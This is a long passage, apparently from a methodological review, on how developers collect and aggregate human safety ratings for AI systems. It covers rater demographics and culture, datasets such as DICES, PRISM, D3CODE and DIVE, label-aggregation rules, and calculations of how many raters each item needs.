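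The second argument is less convincing because the regressions on traits included an effect for each prompt but none for each rater. The same omission produced false confidence in the POPQUORN analysis, so the finding that 10 of 13 traits or factors were significant probably overstates the evidence. The estimated size of the effects is less affected, as Hu and Collier found very similar estimates with and without a rater effect. The 6.9% is also less reliable than the 2.3% because it comes from 24 predictors that describe only 100 people. On average, 24 random numbers attached to each person would explain about a quarter of the differences between those people's average scores.

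Li and colleagues have good evidence that raters differ in consistent ways. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's own scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw everyone's average scores instead. A person's past ratings help predict their future ones, but much of that predictive information seems to lie outside the traits that researchers usually record.

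### Predicting one person's ratings

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about a person from their group's average. For example, an earlier study found that white raters are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but a particular white rater may not be. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, about 22 each, to train a model with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

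The extra layers made no significant difference. On a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, the model scored 68.0 for men without the gender layers and 67.7 with them. For women, it scored 62.2 without them and 62.3 with them. As a control, the researchers assigned raters to groups at random, and the model performed just as well with these groups as with the real ones.

This experiment tested whether demographics improve predictions once a model has seen a person's own ratings. It didn't test whether they help predict the ratings of someone the model hasn't seen, which is the situation a developer faces when recruiting new raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested both situations. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets, which covered offensiveness, chatbot safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. They gave the model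 either the text alone or the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, with an identification number for the rater, or with both the traits and the number.

For new texts rated by people the model had already seen, adding the raters' traits improved its predictions somewhat, and adding their identification numbers improved them much more. Adding both was no better than adding the numbers alone. For raters the model had never seen, neither traits nor numbers meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

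The researchers found that the small gain from traits was largest for familiar raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. There was no consistent gain for familiar raters who shared a common combination. The model had apparently used the unusual combinations to recognise individuals and learned little about how older people or graduates rate texts. Developers who publish raters' traits with their ratings also create a privacy risk, because an unusual combination can identify a person.

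Orlikowski and colleagues mention a contrary result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which raters' traits improved predictions and their identification numbers made them worse. The five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used covered only American raters and four broad traits, so they can't rule out that nationality, or more specific information about a person, would help.

### Differences between countries

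To study nationality directly, Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics as well as where the raters came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

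Demographics reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 5.3%, and cultural zones reduced it by 5.1%. Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variation by a further 4.6% on average. That further reduction was 18.5% in CulturalFrames, a dataset of stereotype ratings for AI-generated images, and averaged 2.7% across the other datasets. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged different images, so the model can't fully separate the effect of culture from that of content. All these percentages are shares of the variation between raters, which is only part of the total variation, so comparing them directly with the 2.3% in PluriHarms makes them look too large.

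Raters' background can change many labels even when it explains only a small share of the variance in ratings. The researchers divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that most raters in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. A developer who left out that quadrant would label these items safe. Such items made up 11% to 14% of the four largest datasets the researchers could test. One was a comment that attacked the Catholic Church as slow to learn. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

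Some of these items were probably flagged by chance, because a quadrant needed only three raters to count. The method could flag an item if two of the three called it unsafe while the other quadrants clearly considered it safe. With two of three raters, the method estimates a 0.69 probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes such cases, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%. On rating scales, they also counted anything above "completely safe" as unsafe in most of the datasets. The true share of labels that depend on culture may well lie between 3% and the original estimate, and even 3% would mean about 3,000 errors in a dataset of 100,000 items.

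### When demographic data are a useful proxy

Demographic data are most useful for deciding whom to recruit. Because measuring every rater's values is expensive, Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing raters by age, gender, ethnicity and cultural quadrant instead. This can widen the range of views in the pool even if these traits are poor predictors of individual raters' judgements. Demographic data can also reveal differences between group averages when each group has many raters and they all rated the same items. They tend to be more informative when the content concerns the group, as with homophobic posts and LGBTQ raters.

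Demographics mislead when one or two people stand in for a whole group, or when a developer uses demographics to simulate raters. Hu and Collier found that adding raters' traits to GPT-4's prompt slightly worsened its predictions of the ratings in Sap's data. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably predict the judgements of the four cultural quadrants. Demographics may be especially unhelpful for predicting harm judgements about chatbots, since *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that, of its five datasets, the one on conversational safety had the weakest demographic signal.

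Group differences found in one pool of raters may also fail to appear in another. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of D3CODE, an international dataset of toxicity ratings, into two demographically similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. The only rater trait that predicted ratings on its own in both was the moral value of care, meaning how much a person prioritises protecting the vulnerable.

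This suggests asking raters about their values, and Sap's second study found some associations with a single question per attitude. However, the more closely a question resembles the rating task, the less it explains. In another dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, the best predictors of how toxic people found a comment were whether they thought it should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it, which is nearly the same as asking for the rating itself.

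Attitude questions also give the developer more control over the result. Raters' answers about whether friends may joke about each other's disabilities would probably predict their choice between the wedding responses better than their age or sex would. But if the developer then chose how many raters of each opinion to hire, it would largely determine the majority label in advance.

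## Collecting safety ratings from diverse raters

A developer that recruits raters by age, sex or ethnicity has less control over the result than one that recruits by opinion, because it doesn't know in advance how each group will answer. But it needs far more than the usual three to five raters per item, and it has to record their demographics. Google's DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset is an example. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe how it was made, from provoking a chatbot to publishing the ratings.

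### Building DICES

The researchers started with about 8,000 conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They sampled 990 of these to compare raters in the United States and India, and 350 to compare groups of raters within the United States. The sample of 350 had roughly equal numbers of conversations already labeled safe and unsafe, so DICES can't show how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers in ordinary use.

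To recruit raters for the 350 conversations, they crossed three age groups (Gen Z, millennial, and Gen X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white) and aimed for ten people in each of the 12 cells. They recruited 123 raters, who each rated all 350 conversations, and later removed 19 for poor-quality work, leaving 104. For the other sample, they recruited 173 people, who each rated only some of the 990 conversations, giving 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

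Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering 16 safety questions with yes, no or unsure. Eight questions were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation, and two about breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. The form for the 990 conversations had 24 questions. For the smaller sample, an in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others verified the label.

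The published dataset has one row for each rater's ratings of each conversation. The row contains all the rater's answers, the rater's gender, ethnicity and age group and, for the smaller sample, how long the rater took. This is the most complete of the four levels of data release that Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz described in 2021.

### One "yes" is enough

Aroyo and colleagues combine each rater's 16 answers about a conversation into one verdict. The verdict is unsafe if any answer is yes, unsure if there is no yes but at least one unsure, and safe if every answer is no. Under this rule, just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings from the 104 remaining raters were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

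One yes is enough for an unsafe verdict, so small chances of a yes add up over many questions. If a rater had a 2.5% chance of answering yes to each question, independently of the others, the chance of at least one yes would be 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%, with 16 questions and 46% with 24. Real answers aren't independent, because a hateful reply tends to draw several yeses at once, so extra questions would add less than this. The share of unsafe verdicts still depends partly on the length of the form, which makes the two DICES samples hard to compare.

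The rule also ignores severity. A rater who thinks a reply promotes a celebrity and one who thinks it incites violence both count as saying "unsafe", so they count as agreeing. If raters used this form on the wedding jokes, someone who objected only that the jokes were unfair to deaf people would count the same as someone who answered yes 16 times. Because the dataset includes the individual answers, its users can apply a different rule, such as one that leaves out the two policy questions.

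### Experts and the crowd

Despite this low bar, the crowd was more lenient than the experts. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, only the experts rated the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did.

The experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, may call some conversations unsafe that the crowd labels safe because they recognise violations that other people miss. The majority vote may also contribute, since it records a conversation as safe even if 45% of raters call it unsafe. The published totals don't show how much each factor contributes. Counting a conversation as unsafe when a third of raters say so would probably catch some of the conversations the majority vote misses, but it would also add others that only the crowd calls unsafe.

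The majority label also depends on who the raters are. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters, so a majority vote among the white raters alone would not have flagged it.

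### Three measures of agreement

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used the 104 raters to test whether people who share a trait agree with each other more than with everyone else. The study measured agreement within each group in three ways. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. Plurality size is the average share of the group that chose its most popular answer. Negentropy measures how concentrated the group's answers are, from 0 when safe, unsafe and unsure get equal shares to about 1.1 when everyone gives the same answer.

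| Group | Raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Plurality size | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 22 | 0.215 | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.705 | 0.411 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.661 | 0.355 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.675 | 0.368 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.744 | 0.498 |

White raters tie for last on alpha but rank first on the other two measures, largely because white men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. Raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement, much as kappa does when harm is rare.

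Plurality size also tends to be higher in small groups. If nine people tossed coins to choose between two answers, their average plurality size would be about 0.64, compared with 0.54 for 104 people. There were only nine white men, so their score of 0.835 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. To allow for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the raters' traits, keeping the groups the same size, and checked how often a random group was as extreme as the real one.

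They then divided each group's alpha by a similar measure of its agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. White men scored 1.26 (0.218 / 0.173) and Asian women 0.54 (0.073 / 0.134). No age group or gender differed significantly on its own, so the researchers advise recruiters for this kind of task to prioritise combinations of ethnicity and gender over age. This advice is tentative, because only the score for white men stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the groups of white men and Asian women had just nine members each.

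A score well below 1 suggests that people in the group hold conflicting views. The DICES survey listed "East or South-East Asian" and "Indian subcontinent" as separate options, but the recruitment cells used a single Asian category, which may have combined raters who tend to judge differently.

### Combinations of traits

Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel regression to ratings by 252 people from both DICES samples. Neither ethnicity nor gender made a clear difference on its own, but they found evidence that the combination did. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 54% less likely than white men to call one unsafe. Averaging the ratings of these two groups of women would hide both differences.

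Some of the other combinations include very few people. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for white raters. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues also found that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, a result they call "striking." The plausible range for that figure is 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference.

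The combinations did not help much with prediction either. Models with and without them both explained about 60% of the variation in ratings, counting the effects of individual raters and conversations.

Age was a strong predictor in the same analysis, whereas no age group stood out in the analysis of agreement. Both can be true because older people could be slightly stricter on average while disagreeing among themselves as much as other age groups do. However, Homan and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the age effect, reporting in their results that older raters gave fewer safe ratings but writing in their discussion that younger raters were more likely to choose unsafe.

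### PRISM, D3CODE and DIVE

Three other datasets also use diverse raters but divide their effort differently.

| Dataset | Material | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, US sample | Chatbot replies to provocation | 350 | 123 | 123 | 12 cells of age and ethnicity |
| DICES, US and India | Chatbot replies to provocation | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | Balanced by country and gender |
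| PRISM | Chatbot responses to the rater's own messages | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 | Samples matched to the UK and US censuses, plus smaller ones elsewhere |
| D3CODE | Social media comments | 4,554 | 4,309 | At least 24 | Eight world regions, balanced by gender and age |
| DIVE | Prompts with AI-generated images | 1,000 | 637 | About 32 | 30 cells of gender, age and ethnicity |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

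PRISM's conversations are far more varied than those in DICES, but since participants rated only their own, it is hard to tell whether two people's scores differ because of the people or the conversations. PRISM's advantage is that its UK and US samples roughly match the population by age, ethnicity and gender. DICES instead recruited groups of similar size to compare them. Only 24% of its American raters are white, so a majority vote in DICES doesn't estimate what most Americans think.

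D3CODE can show differences between regions that DICES can't, because its raters come from 21 countries. Every comment has at least three raters from each region, but three people can't represent a region's view of any one comment, so comparing regions requires pooling many comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that raters in each of North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa agreed noticeably more with each other than with outsiders, with ratios of in-group to outside agreement of 1.22 to 1.36. The ratio for over-50s in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) was 2.2, but this came from dividing 0.137 by 0.061, and both figures indicate very little agreement.

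Saakyan and colleagues examined eight datasets, including PRISM, D3CODE, DIVE and the larger DICES sample, and point out that none balances its raters by both cultural background and demographics. A difference in ratings between countries in these data may therefore partly reflect other differences between the raters, such as ethnicity.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE to study how harmful people find images. They recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 demographic groups, and each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images. Raters scored how harmful they found each image, from 0 to 4, and how harmful other people would find it. Women's scores averaged 0.23 points higher than men's on the first question and 0.09 points higher on the second. Men and women seem to differ more in their own reactions than in their guesses about other people's, so a developer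 that asks only what others would find harmful will record less disagreement.

Groups may also use the same points on scales like these differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2026) proposes ways to measure how well each group's scores reflect the severity of a violation.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared their diverse raters with raters trained in safety policy, and found that the trained raters missed many images that the diverse raters considered biased. This is the opposite of the DICES result, but much of it may come from how the researchers chose the images. They favoured images on which the trained raters were split or had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. By majority vote, trained raters had labelled 53% of the source collection unsafe, but only 24% of the 1,000 images chosen for DIVE. The trained raters were therefore bound to look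 lenient, and the comparison doesn't show how they would do on ordinary images.

### What diverse recruitment costs

At the median of two minutes per conversation, a DICES rater would need almost 12 hours to rate all 350 conversations. The 123 raters together would need about 1,400 hours, or four hours per conversation. Homan and colleagues write that the raters' wages complied with living wage laws but do not give the amount, citing privacy concerns. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. That comes to about $14,300 for the 637 raters they kept, or 45 cents a rating, plus payments to at least 50 people whose work they left out of the main analysis. At the same rate, five ratings per image would have cost about $2,250. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 for all 1,500 participants. None of these figures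 includes staff costs or platform fees.

Paying for so many ratings per item limits how many items a dataset can include. Only about 25 of the 350 DICES conversations (7%) concern medical topics, which is too few to show much about how groups differ on medical advice. Anthropic's researchers instead collected tens of thousands of comparisons, with one rater each, for their early harmlessness data.

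Broad categories also limit what these datasets can show. DIVE's researchers merged categories from the recruitment site, so they counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian. The DICES researchers asked about disability in their survey but didn't recruit by it. A developer who copied their 12 cells to test the wedding jokes might therefore have no deaf raters.

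DIVE recruited only raters who lived in the UK or US, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had already agreed to take part in studies with harmful content. The people most upset by harmful images are probably the least likely to agree to such studies.

### Speed as a sign of quality

Researchers also remove some raters after they have finished rating. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label, and for those who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time. Homan and colleagues add that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was a warning sign, which is awkward for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement. The researchers inspected suspicious raters' answers before removing them.

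The counts before and after show that the checks removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women, a gap that chance would produce only a few times in a hundred. They also removed none of the 22 Latino raters, but 19 of the other 101. The men may have been more careless, or the speed check may remove lenient raters more often than strict ones. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a reply can quickly answer no 16 times, while someone who sees a problem has to work out which questions it falls under. The dataset's published row count includes the 19 removed raters, so its users can check whether putting them back changes the results.

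DIVE's checks targeted leniency more directly. The researchers reviewed anyone who finished in under 20 minutes or chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 images. The second rule was useful because all five of DIVE's attention checks were harmless images, such as a photo of a dog, so a person who clicked "Not at all harmful" every time would pass them. However, the rule also flags people who sincerely find most of the images harmless. Adding a few unmistakably harmful images to the attention checks would have caught careless raters without flagging lenient ones.

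## How many raters each item needs

DICES has more than 100 ratings for each of its 350 conversations, DIVE has about 32 for each image, and most preference datasets have between one and five for each item. The number needed depends on what a developer wants to find out, which might be the best single label for a response, the share of people who object to it, the gap between two groups' ratings, or which of two models is safer.

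### A single item

Suppose 40% of the people a developer could recruit would call a response unsafe, and the developer picks n raters at random from everyone it could recruit. The share of raters who call the response unsafe then estimates the true share p, here 0.4, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). If a share s of people would raise a particular objection, the chance that at least one of the n raters raises it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

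| Raters | Chance that a majority says "unsafe" | Standard error of the estimated share | Chance of hearing an objection held by 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.49 | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.28 | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.22 | 41% |
| 11 | 25% | 0.15 | 69% |
| 29 | 14% | 0.09 | 95% |
| 101 | 2% | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Most people would call this response safe, so a majority for "unsafe" is a mistake if the developer wants the label most people would give. Going from three raters to five costs two thirds more and cuts the chance of that mistake only from 35% to 32%. Clear items need far fewer raters. If only 10% of people found the response unsafe, a majority of three raters would be wrong about 3% of the time.

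The developer can therefore save money by asking two raters first and a third only if they disagree. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions this scheme. The label always matches the majority vote of three raters, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The scheme takes about 2.2 ratings on average for the 10% item and 2.5 for the 40% item.

Estimating the share of people who object to an item takes more than five raters. If 40% of people object, a sample of five will give an estimate of 20% or lower about a third of the time. The standard error with five raters is 0.22, and halving it takes four times as many raters, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100.

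Rare objections are even harder to detect. Three raters will miss an objection held by 10% of people 73% of the time, and the developer needs 29 raters for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. For an objection held by 1% of people, the developer needs 299. It is then much cheaper to recruit people who are likely to hold the objection, such as deaf raters for the wedding jokes.

The same formula gives the chance that a random panel includes anyone from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, five random raters will include none of its members 59% of the time. *NUTMEG* (2025) tested a method for estimating what each subgroup of raters thinks on artificial data, varying the smaller group's share of the pool from 10% to 50% and the number of ratings per item from 3 to 15. The smaller the group, the more ratings the method needed to recover its opinion.

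### A difference between two groups

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another would call the response unsafe. With ten raters from each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 0.21, which is larger than the 0.20 gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 93 raters from each group. If the gap were 45% against 35%, the developer would need about 380 from each. If one group is a tenth of the pool and the developer recruits at random, it has to recruit about 930 raters to get 93 from that group.

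Few developers can afford this for every item, so they usually pool many items and estimate the average gap. If ten people from each group rate 100 similar items, the developer has 1,000 ratings per group, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.02. But the formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person. Some people are stricter than others, and having the same ten people rate more items doesn't average out those differences. If the share of items that people call unsafe varies between members of the same group with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.07, and the developer can get it below 0.067 only by adding people, however many items each person rates.

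*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies how far groups of raters account for polarised ratings, is more optimistic. It concludes that 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate, because adding more improves it only marginally. But each added rater always reduces the standard error by less than the one before, so diminishing gains don't show that the remaining error is small enough. At 20 raters, the standard error for the 40% item is still 0.11. The study also found that some variability remained however many raters it used.

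### Comparing two models

Developers often use ratings to find out which of two models is better. A power analysis, the usual tool for planning such a comparison, estimates the chance that it will detect a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer the second. A comparison with 100 people would find a significant difference over 80% of the time, but one with 25 people would do so only about 30% of the time. Any significant result in favor of the second system from the smaller study would also overstate the true preference, because at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) would have to choose that system.

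That example has one judgement per person. With many items, the developer also has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings of each. Dorner and Hardt study this choice for two classifiers that sort items into two categories, such as safe and unsafe. They define the correct label as the one most of the crowd would give, and find that one rating on each of many items is best for a fixed budget.

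When a fixed number of ratings is used to compare two classifiers, rating more items once each is better than rating a third as many items three times each. If each rater is correct 75% of the time, a majority of three is correct 84% of the time. Wrong labels sometimes make the worse classifier look right, which shrinks the measured gap between the classifiers to a fraction 2q − 1 of its true size, where q is the accuracy of the labels. One rater preserves 0.50 of the gap and three preserve 0.69, a gain of 1.375 times. Using the same ratings to label three times as many items instead makes the random error √3 (1.73) times smaller, and the gain from three raters never exceeds 1.5 times. Dorner and Hardt proved the result for large budgets and found no exception in more than four billion combinations of settings at smaller ones.

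The theorem requires that new items cost little compared with ratings and that label errors do not favour the worse classifier, as they might if that classifier had been trained on part of the test data. Each rater must also be more likely than not to label every item correctly. Dorner and Hardt make an exception when the developer wants a precise error rate for one model, and they recommend first collecting several ratings on a small sample to understand the disagreement.

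Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) gave the same advice, based on real ratings, in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three people judging each translation. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often a repeat study preserved every significant difference the first had found. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Riley and colleagues warn that this may not hold for less expert raters or other tasks.

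### When the spread of opinion matters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion because they started from a different idea of a good model. They assume that a subjective item has no single correct answer, and compare each model's responses with the whole set of human ratings. No public dataset has enough ratings to test every combination of items (N) and ratings per item (K), so they used a simulator:

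1. They fitted curves to a real dataset, showing how the average rating varies between items and how widely raters spread around each average.
2. From these curves they drew N invented items, with K human ratings for each.
3. They drew K responses per item from model A, using the same curves, which makes A as good a match for the raters as a model can be.
4. They drew K responses per item from model B, after shifting each item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε.
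5. They repeated this thousands of times and estimated whether a test would find A significantly better than B.

They applied this to seven datasets, on toxic comments, offensive tweets, hate speech, abuse of chatbots, misogyny and product ratings. Most had three to six ratings per item, but even five to ten were often too few. With 1,000 items, each needed at least 25 ratings when the metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. The total number of ratings needed also rose steeply as the models became more alike. On the toxicity data, it was 500 when ε was 0.2, 2,000 when ε was 0.1 and 10,000 when ε was 0.05.

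The best split of the budget depended on the metric. Mean absolute error benefited more from extra ratings per item, as did a metric that compares the full spread of responses, because noise in an item's ratings directly affects the score. With five raters, an error of around 0.2 in the human average can easily hide a model's advantage of 0.05. A third metric, "wins", counts the items on which A comes closer than B to the human average. Homan and colleagues found that it did better with more items, since a small change in the ratings often leaves the winner unchanged. But when ε was 0.1, the best choice for wins was still 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets, and the best number was clearly lower than for mean absolute error only when the models differed more.

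Two features of the simulation make large panels look better than they may be in practice. First, K sets both the number of responses from each model and the number of human ratings, so part of the benefit comes from sampling the models more often, which costs very little. Second, 2,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only 20 items. That is enough in a simulation where model B is slightly wrong on every item, but real models tend to fail on particular subjects, and 20 items could miss those subjects.

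*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation to data where raters choose among categories. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, though other metrics may need many more. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, says the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. But it agrees that more items help more than more raters when the goal is to match the majority label, which is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's theorem.

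### When the same people rate many items

All these calculations treat ratings as independent. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that real ratings depend on who gave them, and that the independence assumption suits a large pool in which each person rates at most one item. In most projects, each person rates dozens or hundreds of items.

Having each person rate many items can lose a lot of information. If each person rates m items, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ because of that person's general strictness, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent ratings. For example, if 20 people each rate 50 different items and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 ratings give an average about as precise as 170 independent ones would. In the POPQUORN data, allowing for individual raters made the standard error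 of a difference between age groups 3.5 times larger, so each person's 50 ratings gave about as much information about that difference as four ratings from different people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on comparisons between models. They resampled real ratings instead of fitting curves to them, and made one model worse by changing 30% of its responses at random. One method drew a new set of raters for every item, which ignores how a person behaves across items. The other kept each person's ratings across items together. For DICES, where everyone rated every conversation, it drew one panel for all the items. For a Stanford dataset of toxic comments, where five people rated all 20 comments in a batch, it drew whole batches and then raters within them.

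| Data and metric | Fresh raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Stanford toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |

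Each cell shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the best number of ratings per item at that budget. Accuracy means matching the most common human label. On the toxicity data, the budget for accuracy rose fivefold, but Pandita and colleagues tested only a few budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold. One rating per item remained best, which fits the advice to collect more items. On DICES, a significant result for accuracy took 5,000 ratings with either fresh raters or a fixed panel that rated every item, though the fixed-panel result was only just significant. When they changed only 20% of model B's responses, accuracy on DICES reached significance at 25,000 ratings with fresh raters and never did with a fixed panel, even at 50,000.

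For mean absolute error on DICES, the budget stayed at 1,000 ratings, but the best design changed from 25 conversations with 40 raters each to 10 conversations with 100 raters each. In a fixed panel, the same people rate every item, so with 40 ratings per item the whole result depends on 40 people's habits. Adding raters reduces the effect of each person's habits, whereas adding conversations doesn't. The researchers tried at most 100 raters per conversation, so the best number may be higher. A developer shouldn't conclude that 10 conversations are enough to judge a chatbot's safety, for the same reason that 20 comments aren't.

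Having the same person judge both models on an item cancels some of the noise from individual raters, because a strict rater is strict with both. Riley and colleagues found that giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the ranking in their English–German data, compared with assigning translations freely. This costs nothing extra, so a developer comparing models should do it before paying for a larger panel.

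### Ratings for training

When ratings will be used to train a model, the traditional advice is to collect one rating on each of many items, because random mistakes largely cancel during training. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin and colleagues for this advice, but Dorner and Hardt read that paper as showing that the benefit of repeated ratings varies with the subject and the learning algorithm's settings. Dorner and Hardt also describe two earlier results that conflict. Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that repeated ratings were better for some simple classifiers when the labels were very noisy. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that rating new items was better for fine-tuning language models with realistic levels of noise.

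The second result is closer to how developers train assistants, and it supports collecting a single rating per comparison, as in the InstructGPT and early Anthropic data. But it assumes that the model should learn the most common answer. A developer who wants the model to predict how people's answers split needs more ratings per comparison.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many raters each item needs. The training data were 2,179 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on the share of raters who chose each answer, using random subsets of 3 to 100 raters, and measured how closely the predicted shares matched the human ones and whether the model was most uncertain about the items that most divided people.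 The table shows how much of the improvement from training on majority labels to training on the full set of raters each subset achieved, as a percentage. The last two columns repeat the test on the larger DICES sample, where the full set was 58 raters.

| Raters per item | Matching the shares | Finding divisive items | Matching the shares (DICES) | Finding divisive items (DICES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
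| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten raters are enough to match the shares, but finding divisive items takes 20 to 50. The match depends mostly on the size of the largest share, which a few raters can estimate fairly well, while finding divisive items depends on the smaller shares too. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere. The experiment kept the same items throughout, so it doesn't test whether 20 ratings of one item teach a model more than one rating each of 20 items.

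### Running a pilot

Because the right number depends on the purpose, the items and the raters, a developer should estimate it from a pilot before paying for the full dataset. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, describe a simple version. They draw 3, 4, 5 and more raters per item from the ratings they have, 100 times at each size, and compute Krippendorff's alpha each time. They then choose the smallest size at which alpha has a standard deviation of no more than about 0.01. This shows when the agreement score has settled, but a dataset's overall score can be stable while the labels of its borderline items still change from one set of raters to the next. The pilot should therefore test the result that the developer will actually use:

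1. **Set the purpose and the tolerance.** For example, the developer may want the share who object to be within 20 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. For the 40% item, that takes about 24 raters. Setting the tolerance first prevents the developer from stopping wherever the curve happens to look flat.
2. **Choose the items at random from the material the project will use.** Sixty is a reasonable number. Choosing only contentious items would make the project look more expensive than it is.
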